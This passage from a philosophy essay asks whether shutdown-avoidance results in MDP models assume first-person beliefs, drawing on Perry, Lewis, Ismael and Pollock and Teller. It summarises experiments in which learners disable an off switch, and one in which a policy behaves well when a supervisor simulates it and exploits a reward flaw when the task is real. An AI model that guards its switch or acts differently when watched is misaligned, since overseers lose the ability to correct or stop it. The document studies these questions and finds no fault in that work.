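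He then argues that without such representations an agent could never get started. Applied to R7, the argument is as follows.

1. Suppose R7 has the information "the technician's hand is 40 centimetres to the left of R7".
2. R8 could have the same information. To use it, R8 would have to make R7 move, for example by pushing it.
3. If R7 has the information only in this form, it is in the same position as R8 and also has to find a way to make R7 move.
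4. For that, it needs to know how it is related to R7.
5. If this knowledge again has the form "R7 is related to R7 in such and such a way", R8 could have it too, and the problem returns.
6. The regress ends only when R7 has a first-person redundant representation, such as "hand 40 centimetres to the left".

Prosser's conclusion is less damaging to the no-attitudes argument than it may seem. Nothing in "hand 40 centimetres to the left" has to stand for R7, so the regress does not show that R7 needs a self-representation. However, if R7 could speak, it might express this state as "the hand is to *my* left". Prosser is willing to call such states beliefs, because he attributes a belief whenever that helps explain behaviour. R7 has a de se belief by that generous standard, but if a de se belief has to represent oneself as oneself, R7 can reach for the hand without one.

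One could also say that the regress ends in wiring, since Cappelen and Dever's Robbie performs a basic movement when a current runs along a wire, and no further representation is necessary. Prosser holds that if an agent can be wrong about its relation to an object, it must represent that relation. But a robot can also miss the technician's hand because a cable has come loose, which involves no misrepresentation.

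Prosser allows that a god-like agent might be an exception, because it could act simply by specifying an outcome, as one specifies a move in chess, without knowing how the outcome would come about. The formal agent in an MDP is similar, since it selects "block" and the transition probabilities determine the result. Prosser's argument may therefore not apply to the agent in the theorems, but it does apply to a robot that has to use an arm to block.

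### Protecting oneself by accident

The remaining premise is that the behaviour in the models counts as instrumental self-preservation. Molyneux and Teller give a reason to doubt this. They imagine that Perry sends out prizes for a lottery. He learns that a Mr Perry has won and posts the money to the address on file, without realising that he is the winner. He has made himself richer, but he was not trying to. Molyneux and Teller classify actions partly by their objectives, so they count this as a different kind of act from knowingly sending oneself the money.

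R7 might protect itself in the same way if it relied on delivery records and took R7 to be another machine. One could say that R7 is then protecting a useful robot that happens to be itself. But if self-preservation is defined as requiring an agent to think of the threatened thing as itself, the argument's conclusion is false by definition. A more neutral definition requires only that the agent avoid its own end because that end would block its goal. R7 meets this definition, and the technician can't switch it off in either case.

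### The lookup table

The robot that follows instructions on a card carries out an optimal policy without having a goal. Its card is a small lookup table that pairs each situation with an action, and it is hard to see what in the robot would count as a belief or a desire.

If this robot shows instrumental self-preservation, the argument proves that self-preservation needs no beliefs or desires of any kind, which is much more than it was meant to prove. The robot's lack of de se attitudes is then no more surprising than a thermostat's. If the robot does not show instrumental self-preservation, because it has no goal that shutdown would block, then having an optimal policy is not enough to make the third premise true.

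Cappelen and Dever face a similar problem. They imagine a being in which the belief that two and two make four and the desire for a sandwich reliably cause nose-scratching. If any event caused by beliefs and desires is an action, the scratching is an action without first-person beliefs. They don't rely on the example, because many philosophers would say that the attitudes have to cause the action in the right way. They also grant that Robbie plausibly acts only once it has goals, and not when it merely carries out commands.

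A better example for the no-attitudes argument is a robot that stores the transition probabilities and rewards and calculates what to do. It calculates that blocking is worth 9 and waiting 4.5, so it blocks. Now suppose that blocking reduces the reward by 0.1, and that both this planner and the robot with the card are told that R8 will take over the deliveries if R7 goes off. The planner recalculates that waiting is worth 9 and blocking 8.9, so it leaves the technician alone. The robot with the card keeps blocking. The planner had been avoiding shutdown so that the coffee would be delivered, whereas the other robot was only following its card.

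A longer card could include a row for this news, and a long enough one could match the planner in every situation. It would need 2²⁰ rows, or just over a million, to cover 20 yes-or-no facts, and about 1.1 trillion to cover 40. Behaviour alone would not distinguish a robot using such a card from the planner. But somebody would have had to work out what to write in each row, and the goal would arguably belong to that person.

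The planner's stored numbers function partly like beliefs and desires. One is the chance that waiting leads to Off, and another is the value of a cup of coffee. None of them represents the planner. If these numbers count as attitudes, the planner preserves itself as a means to its goal without de se attitudes. If they don't, a machine can guard its switch, and stop guarding it when the coffee is safe, without having any attitudes.

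The planner still depends on its connections. "Threatened" has to come from sensors that watch R7's switch, and "block" has to move R7's arm. If an engineer connected the same planner to R8's arm by mistake, its calculations would be the same, but R7's arm would not block the technician.

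## The argument that the models assume self-location

Listing "block" as an action in an MDP already makes blocking something the agent does, so the modeller cannot connect the planner to the wrong arm. On the reading that opposes the no-attitudes argument, the modeller in this way introduces a first-person element into the theorems before proving anything.

### What the modeller settles beforehand

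The table lists what the modeller of the coffee robot must decide, and what R7 would have to discover if nobody had decided it.

| Part of the model | What the modeller settles | What R7 would otherwise have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| action set | whose movements "block" and "wait" are | which arm it can move |
| state input | whose situation the policy receives, and at what time | whose switch the technician is reaching for, and whether it is happening now |
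| transition probabilities | what those movements lead to, and where they stop making a difference | which switch its arm can cover, and what it could still do after shutdown |
| reward | which sequence of states the total runs over | which future its goal depends on |

The action set is the clearest case of assumed self-location. The models of the coffee robot and the clerk at the coffee machine used the same numbers and differed only in whose movements the modeller had in mind. The action inventory in Cappelen and Dever's model plays the same role as the action set.

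The input specifies a time as well as a system, so the agent never has to work out that the technician is reaching for the switch *now*. If each report reached the robot one step late, "threatened" would arrive after the technician had either switched the robot off or gone away, and blocking would be useless. The policy worth 9 with prompt reports would then be worth at most 4.5.

The transition probabilities give the consequences of the actions, and a terminal state marks where the actions stop making a difference. The terminal state is the closest the model has to a record that the thing at risk is also the thing that acts. A clerk could plug the coffee machine back in after the technician left. If we add that action to Off, leading to Running with no immediate reward, Off is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and waiting is worth 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 9) = 8.55. The gain from blocking shrinks from 4.5 to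 0.45. A robot that is off cannot plug anything in, so the modeller gives Off no exit. But the original table would also fit a clerk who had no way of restarting the machine.

The model sums reward over a single sequence of states, starting from the current one. The modeller decides whether this sequence includes the cups that R8 delivers after R7 is switched off. If the sequence includes them, R7 has no reason to guard its switch.

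*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests why these decisions are easy to overlook. Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. An MDP covers a broad family of decision problems, whereas Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates from experience how good each action is, describes one way an agent might work. Facts about the agent therefore end up in the description of its environment.

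Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system counts as an agent depends on an observer's frame of reference. The frame includes a boundary around the system, a set of causal variables for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions, and standards for what counts as having a goal and as adapting. To illustrate the boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick in someone's hand, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. They consider such choices of frame arbitrary, but acknowledge that one might see the boundary as different in kind, since drawing it selects the system in question. The choice of boundary is the one that matters for R7, and it isn't arbitrary for anyone who wants to predict which arm will move.

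*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes models like AIXI as "dualistic", because the agent stands outside its environment and interacts with it only in set ways. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. It has no well-defined input and output channels, and a large enough environment may contain copies of it.

Putting the agent inside the environment does not by itself remove the modeller's choice. In *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), the environment is a computation that also runs the agent, step by step, through its state transitions. The paper characterises the agent's capabilities by its input-output behaviour, written as a finite string of symbols, but the modeller still has to decide which part of the computation that string belongs to.

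### The argument in premises

We can now state the argument.

1. The modeller's choices fix which thing in the world the agent is.
2. An agent that did not get these choices from a modeller would have to find out the same facts for itself.
3. Finding them out takes a de se belief, or something that does the work of one.
4. The results therefore hold of a system only where something has already done that work.

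Continuing is average-optimal in 18 of the fork's 24 reward orders whether or not any robot knows which robot it is, so the proofs are not in question. The argument is that anyone who uses such a result to predict what a particular machine will do has to assume that the machine's commands reach the arm it has in the model, and that its reports describe the switch that is at risk in the model.

Most of the difficulty is in the phrase "something that does the work of one". An explicit thought, "that's me", could qualify, but perhaps a soldered cable could too. If a cable is enough, the models assume self-location, which is a fact about the agent, without assuming that the agent has any attitude. An argument from self-location to first-person attitudes needs a reason to think that some machines require more than a cable.

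### Which robots need "I"

In *So You Think You Exist?*, Ismael and Pollock (2006) treat first-person thought as a design problem and ask which machines would need a symbol that works like "I".

The simplest machine in the argument is a program that reasons about its moves in chess. Its goal might be that black wins. It must distinguish the position on the board from positions that could follow, so it needs something like the present tense ("the position is B") and an ordering of earlier and later positions. It does not need a term for the present time. It also has no use for "here", since it is aware of only one game and one board. It does not need "I" to pick out its own moves, because its connection to the game already determines which moves it makes.

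The agent in an MDP closely resembles this program. It receives the current state, as the program receives the current position, and chooses from the actions available there, so it can avoid shutdown in the same way the program avoids checkmate.

A robot with a body has to locate objects and move among them. If it will only work in one known setting, its designer can build in a description that fits only its body, such as Ismael and Pollock's "the first type 17 robot constructed". The designer can then express the robot's goals and abilities using this description, and the robot can plan without "I".

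But the description needs a privileged role, because the robot's perceptual system must automatically place whatever it sees relative to the first type 17 robot. The robot cannot begin by looking for that robot in its visual field, since it would have to know where things were before it could find anything. Ismael and Pollock conclude that the description isn't really functioning as a description. The robot would also lose its grounds for everything it had learned by perception if it discovered that nothing fitted the description.

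A general-purpose robot has to cope with surroundings that its designer cannot predict, so the designer can't rely on any built-in description. Ismael and Pollock argue that the robot needs de se terms for two reasons. First, many goals, like most human ones, are about whoever has them, though this reason doesn't apply to a robot whose goal is that there be coffee on the desk. Second, the robot has to judge what it can do, and they think this would require de se terms even if none of its goals were egocentric.

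Ismael and Pollock's reasoning about abilities can be applied to R7. R7's body changes as parts wear out and engineers replace them, so R7 has to learn what it can do. It uses a record of having covered its switch to learn that it can do so. For the record to be useful, R7 must distinguish the times when it raised its arm from the times when somebody else pushed the arm up. It therefore needs access to what it was trying to do, and they say that this access will produce judgments of the form "I am trying to do such-and-such".

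They also imagine a machine that has to discover which body it controls. It sees through cameras fixed in the corners of a room, its electronics are in a box on the ceiling, and its hands travel around the floor on electric carts. It learns which hands are its own by comparing the movements it senses in them with the movements it sees. It can then learn to relieve its "hunger" by backing the hands up to a wall socket, where their batteries recharge. It never needs to know where it is, and Ismael and Pollock doubt that it has a location at all.

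The argument about abilities is weaker for a simple learner. Q-learning keeps an estimate for each pair of state and action, and adjusts it after each action. If only R7's commands enter the record, R7 doesn't need to label them "mine". When somebody pushes its arm, the algorithm credits the result to R7's last command, and the estimates become slightly less accurate. Ismael and Pollock say only that it is hard to see an alternative to introspection, and a record with a single source is one. But R7 can do without the label only because somebody kept the other robots' commands out of the record.

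Ismael and Pollock's flexible robot needs a symbol that its programs use in certain ways to connect perception, goals and action. The robot would plan equally well if the symbol referred to nothing. Ismael and Pollock build a case that it does refer to nothing, and that the same may be true of the human "I". They find the case strong but say that nobody could rationally accept its conclusion about themselves. If the robot's "I" did refer to nothing, the robot would think in the first person without a self-representation, since the symbol would not stand for the robot.

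### Wiring and attitudes

A defender of the no-attitudes argument can accept that every real robot needs some counterpart to the modeller's choices, and reply that wiring can serve as that counterpart, since how a machine's parts connect is a fact about the machine and not one of its attitudes. For example, a thermostat regulates the boiler it is wired to, but nobody supposes that it believes the boiler is its own.

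In *Robots, Action, and the Essential Indexical* (2012), Paul Teller, who also worked on the machine with the Designated Agent file, shows how much wiring can achieve. He describes robots of different colours on a grid surrounded by mirrors, where each robot can see every robot, including itself. A message board displays instructions such as "Red robot: move to B5". Each robot has separate modules for perceiving, deliberating and acting, and two modules belong to the same robot if a wire connects them.

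A robot can find out in two ways whether a message is for it. Its designer can store its colour in a register, so that the robot only has to compare the register with the message. Or the robot can stamp its feet and look in the mirrors to see what colour the stamping robot is. Only one robot moves at a time, so the stamping robot's colour must be its own.

This solves Perry's problem for the robots. The board announces that the red robot is trailing sugar from a torn bag, and each robot checks its colour. Only the red one finds a match, so only it patches its bag. If the board announced instead that a technician was about to switch off the red robot, the red robot could cover its switch in the same way, without needing "I" anywhere in its memory.

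Teller does not suggest that people work like this, and recognises that some philosophers would deny that robots act at all. Teller replies that even then, the robots can act on behalf of their designers, whose purposes give the messages their meaning. One might object that the designers' first-person thoughts come along with their purposes, but Teller suspects that this begs the question. The designers do contribute something important by ensuring that only one robot moves at a time. Otherwise, the red robot might see two robots stamping and be unable to tell which was itself.

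A result about learning algorithms also supports the wiring view. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019), Jiang points out that the optimal values of actions generally depend on where one draws the line between agent and environment. For example, the agent could include all the layers of a neural network or only the last few. Yet many existing algorithms behave the same wherever the line falls, once the designer has fixed how they approximate values, so the choice of boundary can hardly give such an algorithm a hidden belief. This does not extend to every choice the modeller makes. Connecting R7's planner to R8's arm changes which arm moves because, unlike redrawing the line, it changes the cables.

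The opposing side can answer that Teller's robots have more than wiring. When the red robot finds a match, it enters a state that leads it to act on information about the red robot, which is what Perry's belief did for him in the supermarket. Millikan (2021), in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, likewise holds that thoughts of this kind are essential because of their function. In one of her examples, a guard tells a prisoner that the trigger for the cell door is under her left index finger. The prisoner can escape without perceiving anything, as long as she knows how to press that finger.

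One test for separating wiring from attitudes is whether the robot stores anything that could be false. If somebody repaints the red robot green and it relies on its register, it will go on answering to "red", which looks like a mistaken belief. If it stamps its feet, it will correct itself at the next message. A cable from the planner to an arm can be in the wrong socket, but it doesn't store a claim about whose arm it is. By this test, Teller's robots have something like beliefs about which robots they are. The agent in an MDP has none, because the model's definition fixes how its choices connect to its actions and the agent stores no information about that connection.

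### Self-location in the input

Lewis's work suggests a different reply. Even if the action set gives the agent no belief, the state it receives may already have self-locating content.

Lewis took up an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a cat wants to escape from a dog by getting onto a roof. Listing the possible worlds in which the cat is on the roof does not fully describe this desire, because some worlds contain two similar cats, one on a roof and the other in the dog's jaws, and the list would not settle which of them the cat wants to be. Quine suggested marking a point in each world. A *centred world* is a world with such a mark, and the cat wants the mark to be in a cat that is safely on a roof. Lewis noted that the mark could equally pick out an inhabitant rather than a point.

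Lewis then asked what would happen to decision theory if all attitudes were de se, and answered "very little". One assigns probabilities and utilities to centred worlds instead of ordinary ones, and everything else stays the same. In his example, an amnesiac named Lingens knows he is lost either in the Stanford library, where the way out is down, or in the Widener library, where it is up. He also knows that each library has a lost amnesiac in it. If he thinks it 70 per cent likely that he is the one at Stanford, he should go down. The 70 per cent is the probability that he is that amnesiac, not that the world is a certain way, because both amnesiacs exist in any case.

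Suppose that R7 and R8 run the same program and both receive the input "Threatened", but a technician is reaching only for R7's switch. The input is correct for R7 and incorrect for R8, and it would become incorrect for R7 too once the technician left. Like Lewis's contents, it distinguishes between robots and times within one world. Lewis makes a related point about a madman called Heimson, who thinks he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson believes about himself exactly what Hume believed about himself, but only Hume was right.

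On this view, the models already contain first-person content, at least when each state describes one robot's situation. If a state describes the whole building, as in "R7 threatened, R8 running", it is either correct for both robots or incorrect for both. The input still locates the agent in time, but only the action set determines which robot is choosing.

By this argument, a thermostat would also have self-locating content. Its reading of 19 degrees is correct for the room it is in but may be wrong for the room next door. If this is enough for a de se belief, the models do assume such beliefs, but so does every account of a working sensor.

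In a course handout, Holton (2005) distinguishes two claims in Lewis's account. The first is that the contents of belief are properties, such as being on the tallest mountain, which can also be represented using centred worlds. The second is that believing is *ascribing* a property to oneself, which puts the de se element in the attitude and not in its content. The centred content of "Threatened" gives us only the property. We know only that R7 receives a signal, so we would still need a reason to say that R7 ascribes the property to itself.

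Lewis's general view of the mind may provide one. He held that beliefs and desires are whatever states play the causal roles that common-sense psychology gives them. The planner's "Threatened" state plays part of the role of a belief, because the planner's sensors cause it and it combines with the value of coffee to produce blocking. In the robot that follows a card, "Threatened" leads to blocking regardless of what blocking would achieve, so it plays much less of that role, and the thermostat's reading plays no more of it. This standard is stricter than it first appeared, but a planner with three states and a few stored numbers may still meet it.

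Valente (2017), in *What is special about indexical attitudes?*, discusses a similar problem with extending Lewis's approach to names. One could say that "Lingens" refers to the person whom others called "Lingens" when I learned the name from them. Thoughts about Lingens, and about most other particular things, would then include a reference to the thinker. Valente observes that this would show only that we have many more indexical attitudes than we supposed, not that they are nothing special.

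The argument about self-location faces the same difficulty. If all beliefs are de se, as Lewis holds, the models assume de se beliefs only in the sense that they assume beliefs, and R7's information about its switch is no more first-personal than its information about the cup. If a de se belief must instead represent its owner, "Threatened" does not qualify, because no part of it stands for R7. The argument does show that the models assume self-location, but unless a planner's inputs count as first-person attitudes, it does not show that the models assume such attitudes.

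### Why the assumption concerns belief more than desire

The modeller's choices bear mainly on what the agent would otherwise have to believe. Ninan sets out a pattern that explanations of action might always follow:

- If I do this, then *p*.
- I want it to be the case that *p*.
- So I should do this.

The outcome *p* need not involve the agent. When a bear is chasing Al, he wants the bear to leave, and Betty can want exactly the same thing. The relevant "I" is in the agent's belief about what an action would bring about. Ninan finds it plausible enough that explanations of action always include such a belief, though he doesn't pursue the idea. He adds that this would not by itself settle what kind of content the belief has.

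In an MDP, the transition probabilities represent these conditional beliefs, and the reward represents the desire. Copying each from one robot to another shows how they differ. When both robots want R7 to deliver coffee, copying R7's reward into R8 changes nothing, because R8 already has the same goal. But if we copied R7's transition probabilities into R8, R8 would expect to protect R7 by raising its own arm, and would do that instead of telephoning the supervisor.

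Ismael and Pollock's argument about abilities supports the same conclusion, since it applies even to an agent with no egocentric goals. But they suggest that human goals are nearly always egocentric, and that even someone who wants world peace wants peace "in my world among beings like me". The selfless desires Nolan discusses are a reason to doubt this. Even if it is true, R7 and R8 are in the same world, so a goal about "my world" would not distinguish them.

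The current time also matters less for the agent's goal than for its state input. The agent discounts future rewards from the present step, but with a constant discount rate, discounting every reward from a fixed date would rank the available policies in the same order. If each step lasts a minute, a cup delivered at 12.04 counts for 0.9 of a cup delivered at 12.03, whether the agent is deciding at noon or at 12.02. A state report that arrives one step late, however, is useless.

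People's desires are often harder to detach from the present. Lewis describes looking forward to an evening when he would sit by the fire and think "Thank goodness that's over" about the year's graduate admissions. His desire was to be past admissions, rather than for them to fall on particular dates.

Some artificial goals also depend on who has them, as when an agent maximises the reward it receives. A goal such as coffee on the desk does not, but it can still lead to shutdown avoidance. Designers therefore can't prevent a robot from guarding its switch just by keeping every mention of the robot out of its goal. R7 only needs to predict that the coffee depends on the switch and be able to move an arm over it.

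## Cases where the action set does not settle what is the agent's own

In an ordinary MDP, an agent that chooses to block does block. This is not guaranteed for a real robot, because a supervisor can override its command, a worn motor can turn the command into the wrong movement, and the program may lack the information to identify which body it is running. In these cases the list of actions does not determine which events in the world count as the agent's own.

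### When the command and the movement differ

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend an MDP with a rule P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a actually occurs in state s when the learner's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action MDP. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which actions occur with the probabilities the policy gives them. The paper calls π the *virtual* policy and the resulting behaviour the *empirical* policy.

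The rule can depend on the whole policy, not just on the action the policy picks now. It can therefore describe faulty motors or physical damage, as well as a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent proceed.

Suppose R7's task is to carry a cup to the desk. It can set off at once, or spend one step covering its off switch and then set off. From the corridor it can deliver the cup for a reward of 10 or give up for a reward of 0, and either ends the run. If the switch is exposed, a supervisor replaces "deliver" with "give up" half the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, setting off at once is worth 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 4.5, and covering the switch first is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. If the supervisor never interfered, setting off at once would be worth 9 and covering the switch would waste a step.

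What R7 learns to do depends on the objective behind its learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt compare several objectives that give the same optimal policies in an ordinary MDP.

*Reward maximisation* compares whole policies by the reward they actually collect, as evolution strategies do when they repeatedly vary a policy and keep the versions that do well. Proposition 1 states that a policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal in the modified-action MDP. R7 covers the switch for this objective.

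*Bellman optimality* is the objective behind Q-learning. It defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the average over s′ of [the largest Q(s′, a′)]

The rule P_A does not appear in this equation, so the solution is the same as if nobody modified any actions, which proves proposition 2. R7 values the corridor at 10 and setting off at 9, so it leaves the switch alone.

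The remaining objectives replace the best next action with the next action under the current policy, as the Sarsa algorithm does. In a modified-action MDP, "the next action" could mean the action the policy chooses or the action that occurs. The *virtual policy value* objective uses the chosen action, and by proposition 3 its solutions also ignore the interference. The *empirical policy value* objective uses the action that occurs, and by proposition 4 it gives any policy the value of the behaviour the policy actually produces. Under this objective, R7 values the exposed corridor at 5 and setting off at 4.5, so it covers the switch.

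Q-learning can go through hundreds of interruptions without being affected by them because it records the action that occurred. When the supervisor substitutes "give up", the algorithm credits the reward of 0 to "give up", and its estimate for "deliver" stays at 10. If it recorded R7's command instead, half the entries for "deliver" would show a reward of 0, the estimate would fall to 5, and R7 would cover the switch under Q-learning too.

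Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can choose between these treatments if the interference depends only on the state and on what the policy does there. Recording the command makes the interference part of the environment's transitions, which Q-learning takes into account. So whether R7 guards its switch can depend on which event the designer records as R7's action.

This partly supports both readings of the shutdown results. Whether R7 avoids shutdown depends on one entry in a table, and neither version of the table contains anything that represents R7. But in choosing that entry, the designer again decides what is R7's own.

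### Safe interruptibility

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a narrower case in 2016, in which an operator temporarily replaces the agent's policy with a fixed one. They called an agent safely interruptible, roughly, if such interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do. According to Langlois and Everitt, Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning and a variant of Sarsa ignore interruptions, while ordinary Sarsa does not.

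A later hypothesis, that this difference depends on whether a learner is *on-policy*, fails because the virtual version of Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interference. An on-policy learner estimates the value of the policy it is currently following. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of the best policy, whatever it is doing at the time.

Langlois and Everitt also prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa reach the solutions that ignore interference, provided that every action occurs infinitely often in every state. A supervisor can prevent that condition from being met. If the supervisor stopped R7 every time its switch was exposed, "deliver" would never occur in that corridor, and we could not use the theorem to predict what R7 would learn.

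The empirical version of Sarsa converges if its objective has a solution, but sometimes there isn't one. In one example, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same choice. If the policy is certain to choose action 3, a supervisor substitutes action 2. A policy that always chose action 1 could do better by taking action 3 once first, which would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. But if the policy became certain to choose action 3, the supervisor would replace its next action with action 2, and action 3 would be worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. Mixing the actions does not give a solution either. The problem arises because the objective accounts for interference with every later action but not with the current one.

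This asymmetry affects how a learner can evade control. Langlois and Everitt distinguish between changing the world so that interference matters less, for example by disabling an off switch, and shaping the policy so that it does not trigger interference. Under the empirical policy value objective, the learner has a reason only to change the world. Under reward maximisation it has a reason to do both, and under the remaining objectives it has a reason to do neither.

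### A supervisor, an off switch and a bottle of whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in three small environments. In the first, the learner chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and it ends up in the other setting 10 per cent of the time. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the learner acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the learner receives a penalty of 3.

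Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs, each 10 million steps long. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment, and the last row shows an honest policy for comparison.

| Learner | Setting chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
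| evolution strategy | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |
| (honest policy) | reality | completes | completes | 1.8 |

The evolution strategy found a policy that behaves well when the supervisor simulates it and exploits the flaw when the task is real. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", a term for an AI that cooperates until it no longer has to. The policy does this without any representation of being watched, since it consists of nine numbers, one for each pairing of three states with three actions, and none of them stands for the learner or the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, even though they get less reward, because the supervisor can see what they are trying to do.

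The other two environments are grids that the learner has to cross. In one, a supervisor has a 50 per cent chance of permanently stopping the learner on its way to the goal, unless the learner first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky is on the direct route. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the learner's own 90 per cent of the time.

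| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| evolution strategy | yes | no |

Virtual Sarsa's result in the off-switch grid is the least reliable, since individual runs fluctuated between strategies, probably because of a fixed learning rate. With that caveat, every learner that leaves the off switch alone also drinks the whisky, because it ignores damage to its own control for the same reason that it ignores interruptions. A designer who wants a robot that accepts shutdown but takes care of its motors has to treat the two cases differently, for example by recording commands in one and movements in the other.

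In a further experiment, the policy selects among three options worth 1, 0 and −1, but the environment tends to carry out whichever ones the policy gives the *lowest* probability. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always select the best option and earn −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy selects the worst option 65 per cent of the time and the best only 2 per cent of the time, and it earns 0.55. It adapts to the environment's substitutions without representing them, because it compares policies only by their total reward.

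These problems are tiny, and the convergence theorems cover learners that keep a separate estimate for every state and action, which large neural networks do not. The problems still show that a learner can avoid interruption, avoid self-damage and evade a supervisor without a self-model.

It is harder to say which system is doing the avoiding. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse on ice, with cheese to its right 90 per cent of the time and to its left otherwise. The mouse moves the way it chooses 75 per cent of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice got worse and the mouse slipped 75 per cent of the time, choosing right would succeed only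 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that knew this would choose left.

By this definition, a policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, because it would not change if the world did. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent instead. In the off-switch grid, a finished policy would keep pressing the button even if somebody had disconnected it. The training process would adapt, but the off switch does not threaten it, because training continues after every interruption. The supervisor therefore stops a different system from the one that adapts to the threat. This makes it doubtful that the experiment shows *self*-preservation, even in the neutral sense that requires no thought of oneself.

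### Driving one of two robots

In all of these cases, the learner's commands go to a known body. Now suppose that a program drives either robot A or robot B, with equal probability, and has no information about which. A technician is about to switch off A. The program can cover the switch of whichever robot it drives. Covering the switch lowers the program's utility by 3, and that robot staying on raises it by 10.

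| | If it drives A | If it drives B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| cover the switch | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| do nothing | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| find out first, then choose | 7 | 10 | 8.5 |

If the program can't find out which robot it drives, it does best to cover the switch. It doesn't need to identify its robot to protect it, because the command "cover" reaches the right switch whichever robot it drives. Finding out would raise its expected payoff by 1.5, since it could then skip covering and save 3 whenever it drives B. More generally, if the probability of driving A is p, doing nothing has an expected payoff of 10(1 − p), so covering is better whenever p is above 0.3.

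An ordinary MDP would tell the program which robot it drives as part of the state. A *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, hides some or all of the state and gives the agent observations that depend on it. The agent keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and updates it after each observation:

new belief in s′ ∝ P(observation | s′, a) × the sum over s of [P(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s]

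The two-robot example needs only one hidden variable, "the robot these outputs drive", which is either A or B. Since its value doesn't change over time, the sum on the right equals the old belief.

Suppose the program sends the command "raise arm" and watches A through a camera. A's arm goes up with probability 0.9 if the program drives A, and with probability 0.1 if it drives B. If the arm goes up, the program's probability that it drives A rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and it covers the switch for a value of 7. If the arm stays down, that probability falls to 0.1, and doing nothing is worth 9. The two results are equally likely, so the test raises the expected value from 7 to 8.

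In some versions of the example, the hidden variable doesn't matter. Suppose the program values A staying on at 10, whichever robot it drives, and can send a guard to A at a loss of 3 instead of covering its own switch. Sending the guard is then worth 7 in both cases, so the program gains nothing by finding out which robot it drives. The table shows the gain from finding out in all four combinations.

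| | It values its own robot staying on | It values A staying on |
|---|---|---|
| it can cover its own robot's switch | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| it can send a guard to A | 1.5 | 0 |

In the top right corner, for instance, covering is worth 7 if the program drives A and −3 if it drives B, for an average of 2. A program that knew which robot it drove would cover only when it drove A, for an average of 3.5. Knowing this therefore matters as long as either the action or the payoff depends on which robot the program drives. A selfless goal makes this knowledge unnecessary only if the program can also act on the threatened robot whichever one it drives.

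### Is the hidden variable a de se belief?

Defenders of first-person attitudes can say that the program is in Perry's position in the supermarket. It knows that a technician is about to switch off A, which gives it a reason to cover its switch to the extent that it believes A is the robot it drives. On Molyneux and Teller's account, a belief is de se because of its connection to action, and this variable has that connection.

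Opponents can reply that the variable concerns how a cable is connected. "The robot these outputs drive" is a description, and the technician who plugged in the cable could assign probabilities to the same two possibilities and update them from the same camera. The belief would then be impersonal, about a certain program's outputs. The wiring would explain why it moves an arm when the program holds it but not when the technician does.

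The word "these" in the description complicates this reply. The technician would have to pick out the program's outputs by name or location, but the program never has to pick them out. The modeller no longer tells the program which robot it drives, but still tells it which outputs are its own. The modeller could make this a second hidden variable, but the program would then need a way to act on its belief about the outputs. As with Prosser's regress, this has to end in an output that simply carries whatever the program computes.

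The same POMDP also fits two different situations. In the first, someone connects a single program to one of the two robots, chosen by coin toss. The program does not know an ordinary fact about the world, since the cable goes to A in some possible worlds and to B in others. In the second, two copies of the program are running, one in each robot. Each copy might know every fact about the building and still not know which robot it drives, just as Lewis's gods did not know which mountain they lived on.

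A copy in the second story faces the same probabilities and payoffs as the single program in the first, so the mathematics does not determine whether the missing knowledge is about the world or about the agent's place in it. An impersonal belief about a cable seems to be enough in the first story, but in the second the knowledge seems to have to be de se, if the program has beliefs at all.

Some cognitive scientists think a POMDP needs additions to describe an agent with a self. Paul, Ullman and colleagues (2023) define "having a self" as the computational ability to *centre* oneself (to orient oneself in an environment while representing oneself as an agent in it) and to re-centre when an unexpected problem arises. *Reverse-engineering the Self*, Zhou's (2023) slide presentation of this work, gives the example of waking in an unfamiliar dark room. You feel around for the light switch, turn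 on the light and see from the clock that you are late for a meeting. The light no longer matters because you now have a different problem to solve.

The "enriched" POMDP divides the state into a part for the world (which objects are where) and a part for the agent ("where am I"). In the two-robot example, labelling the hidden variable "where am I" does not by itself change the values, which remain 7, 5 and 8.5.

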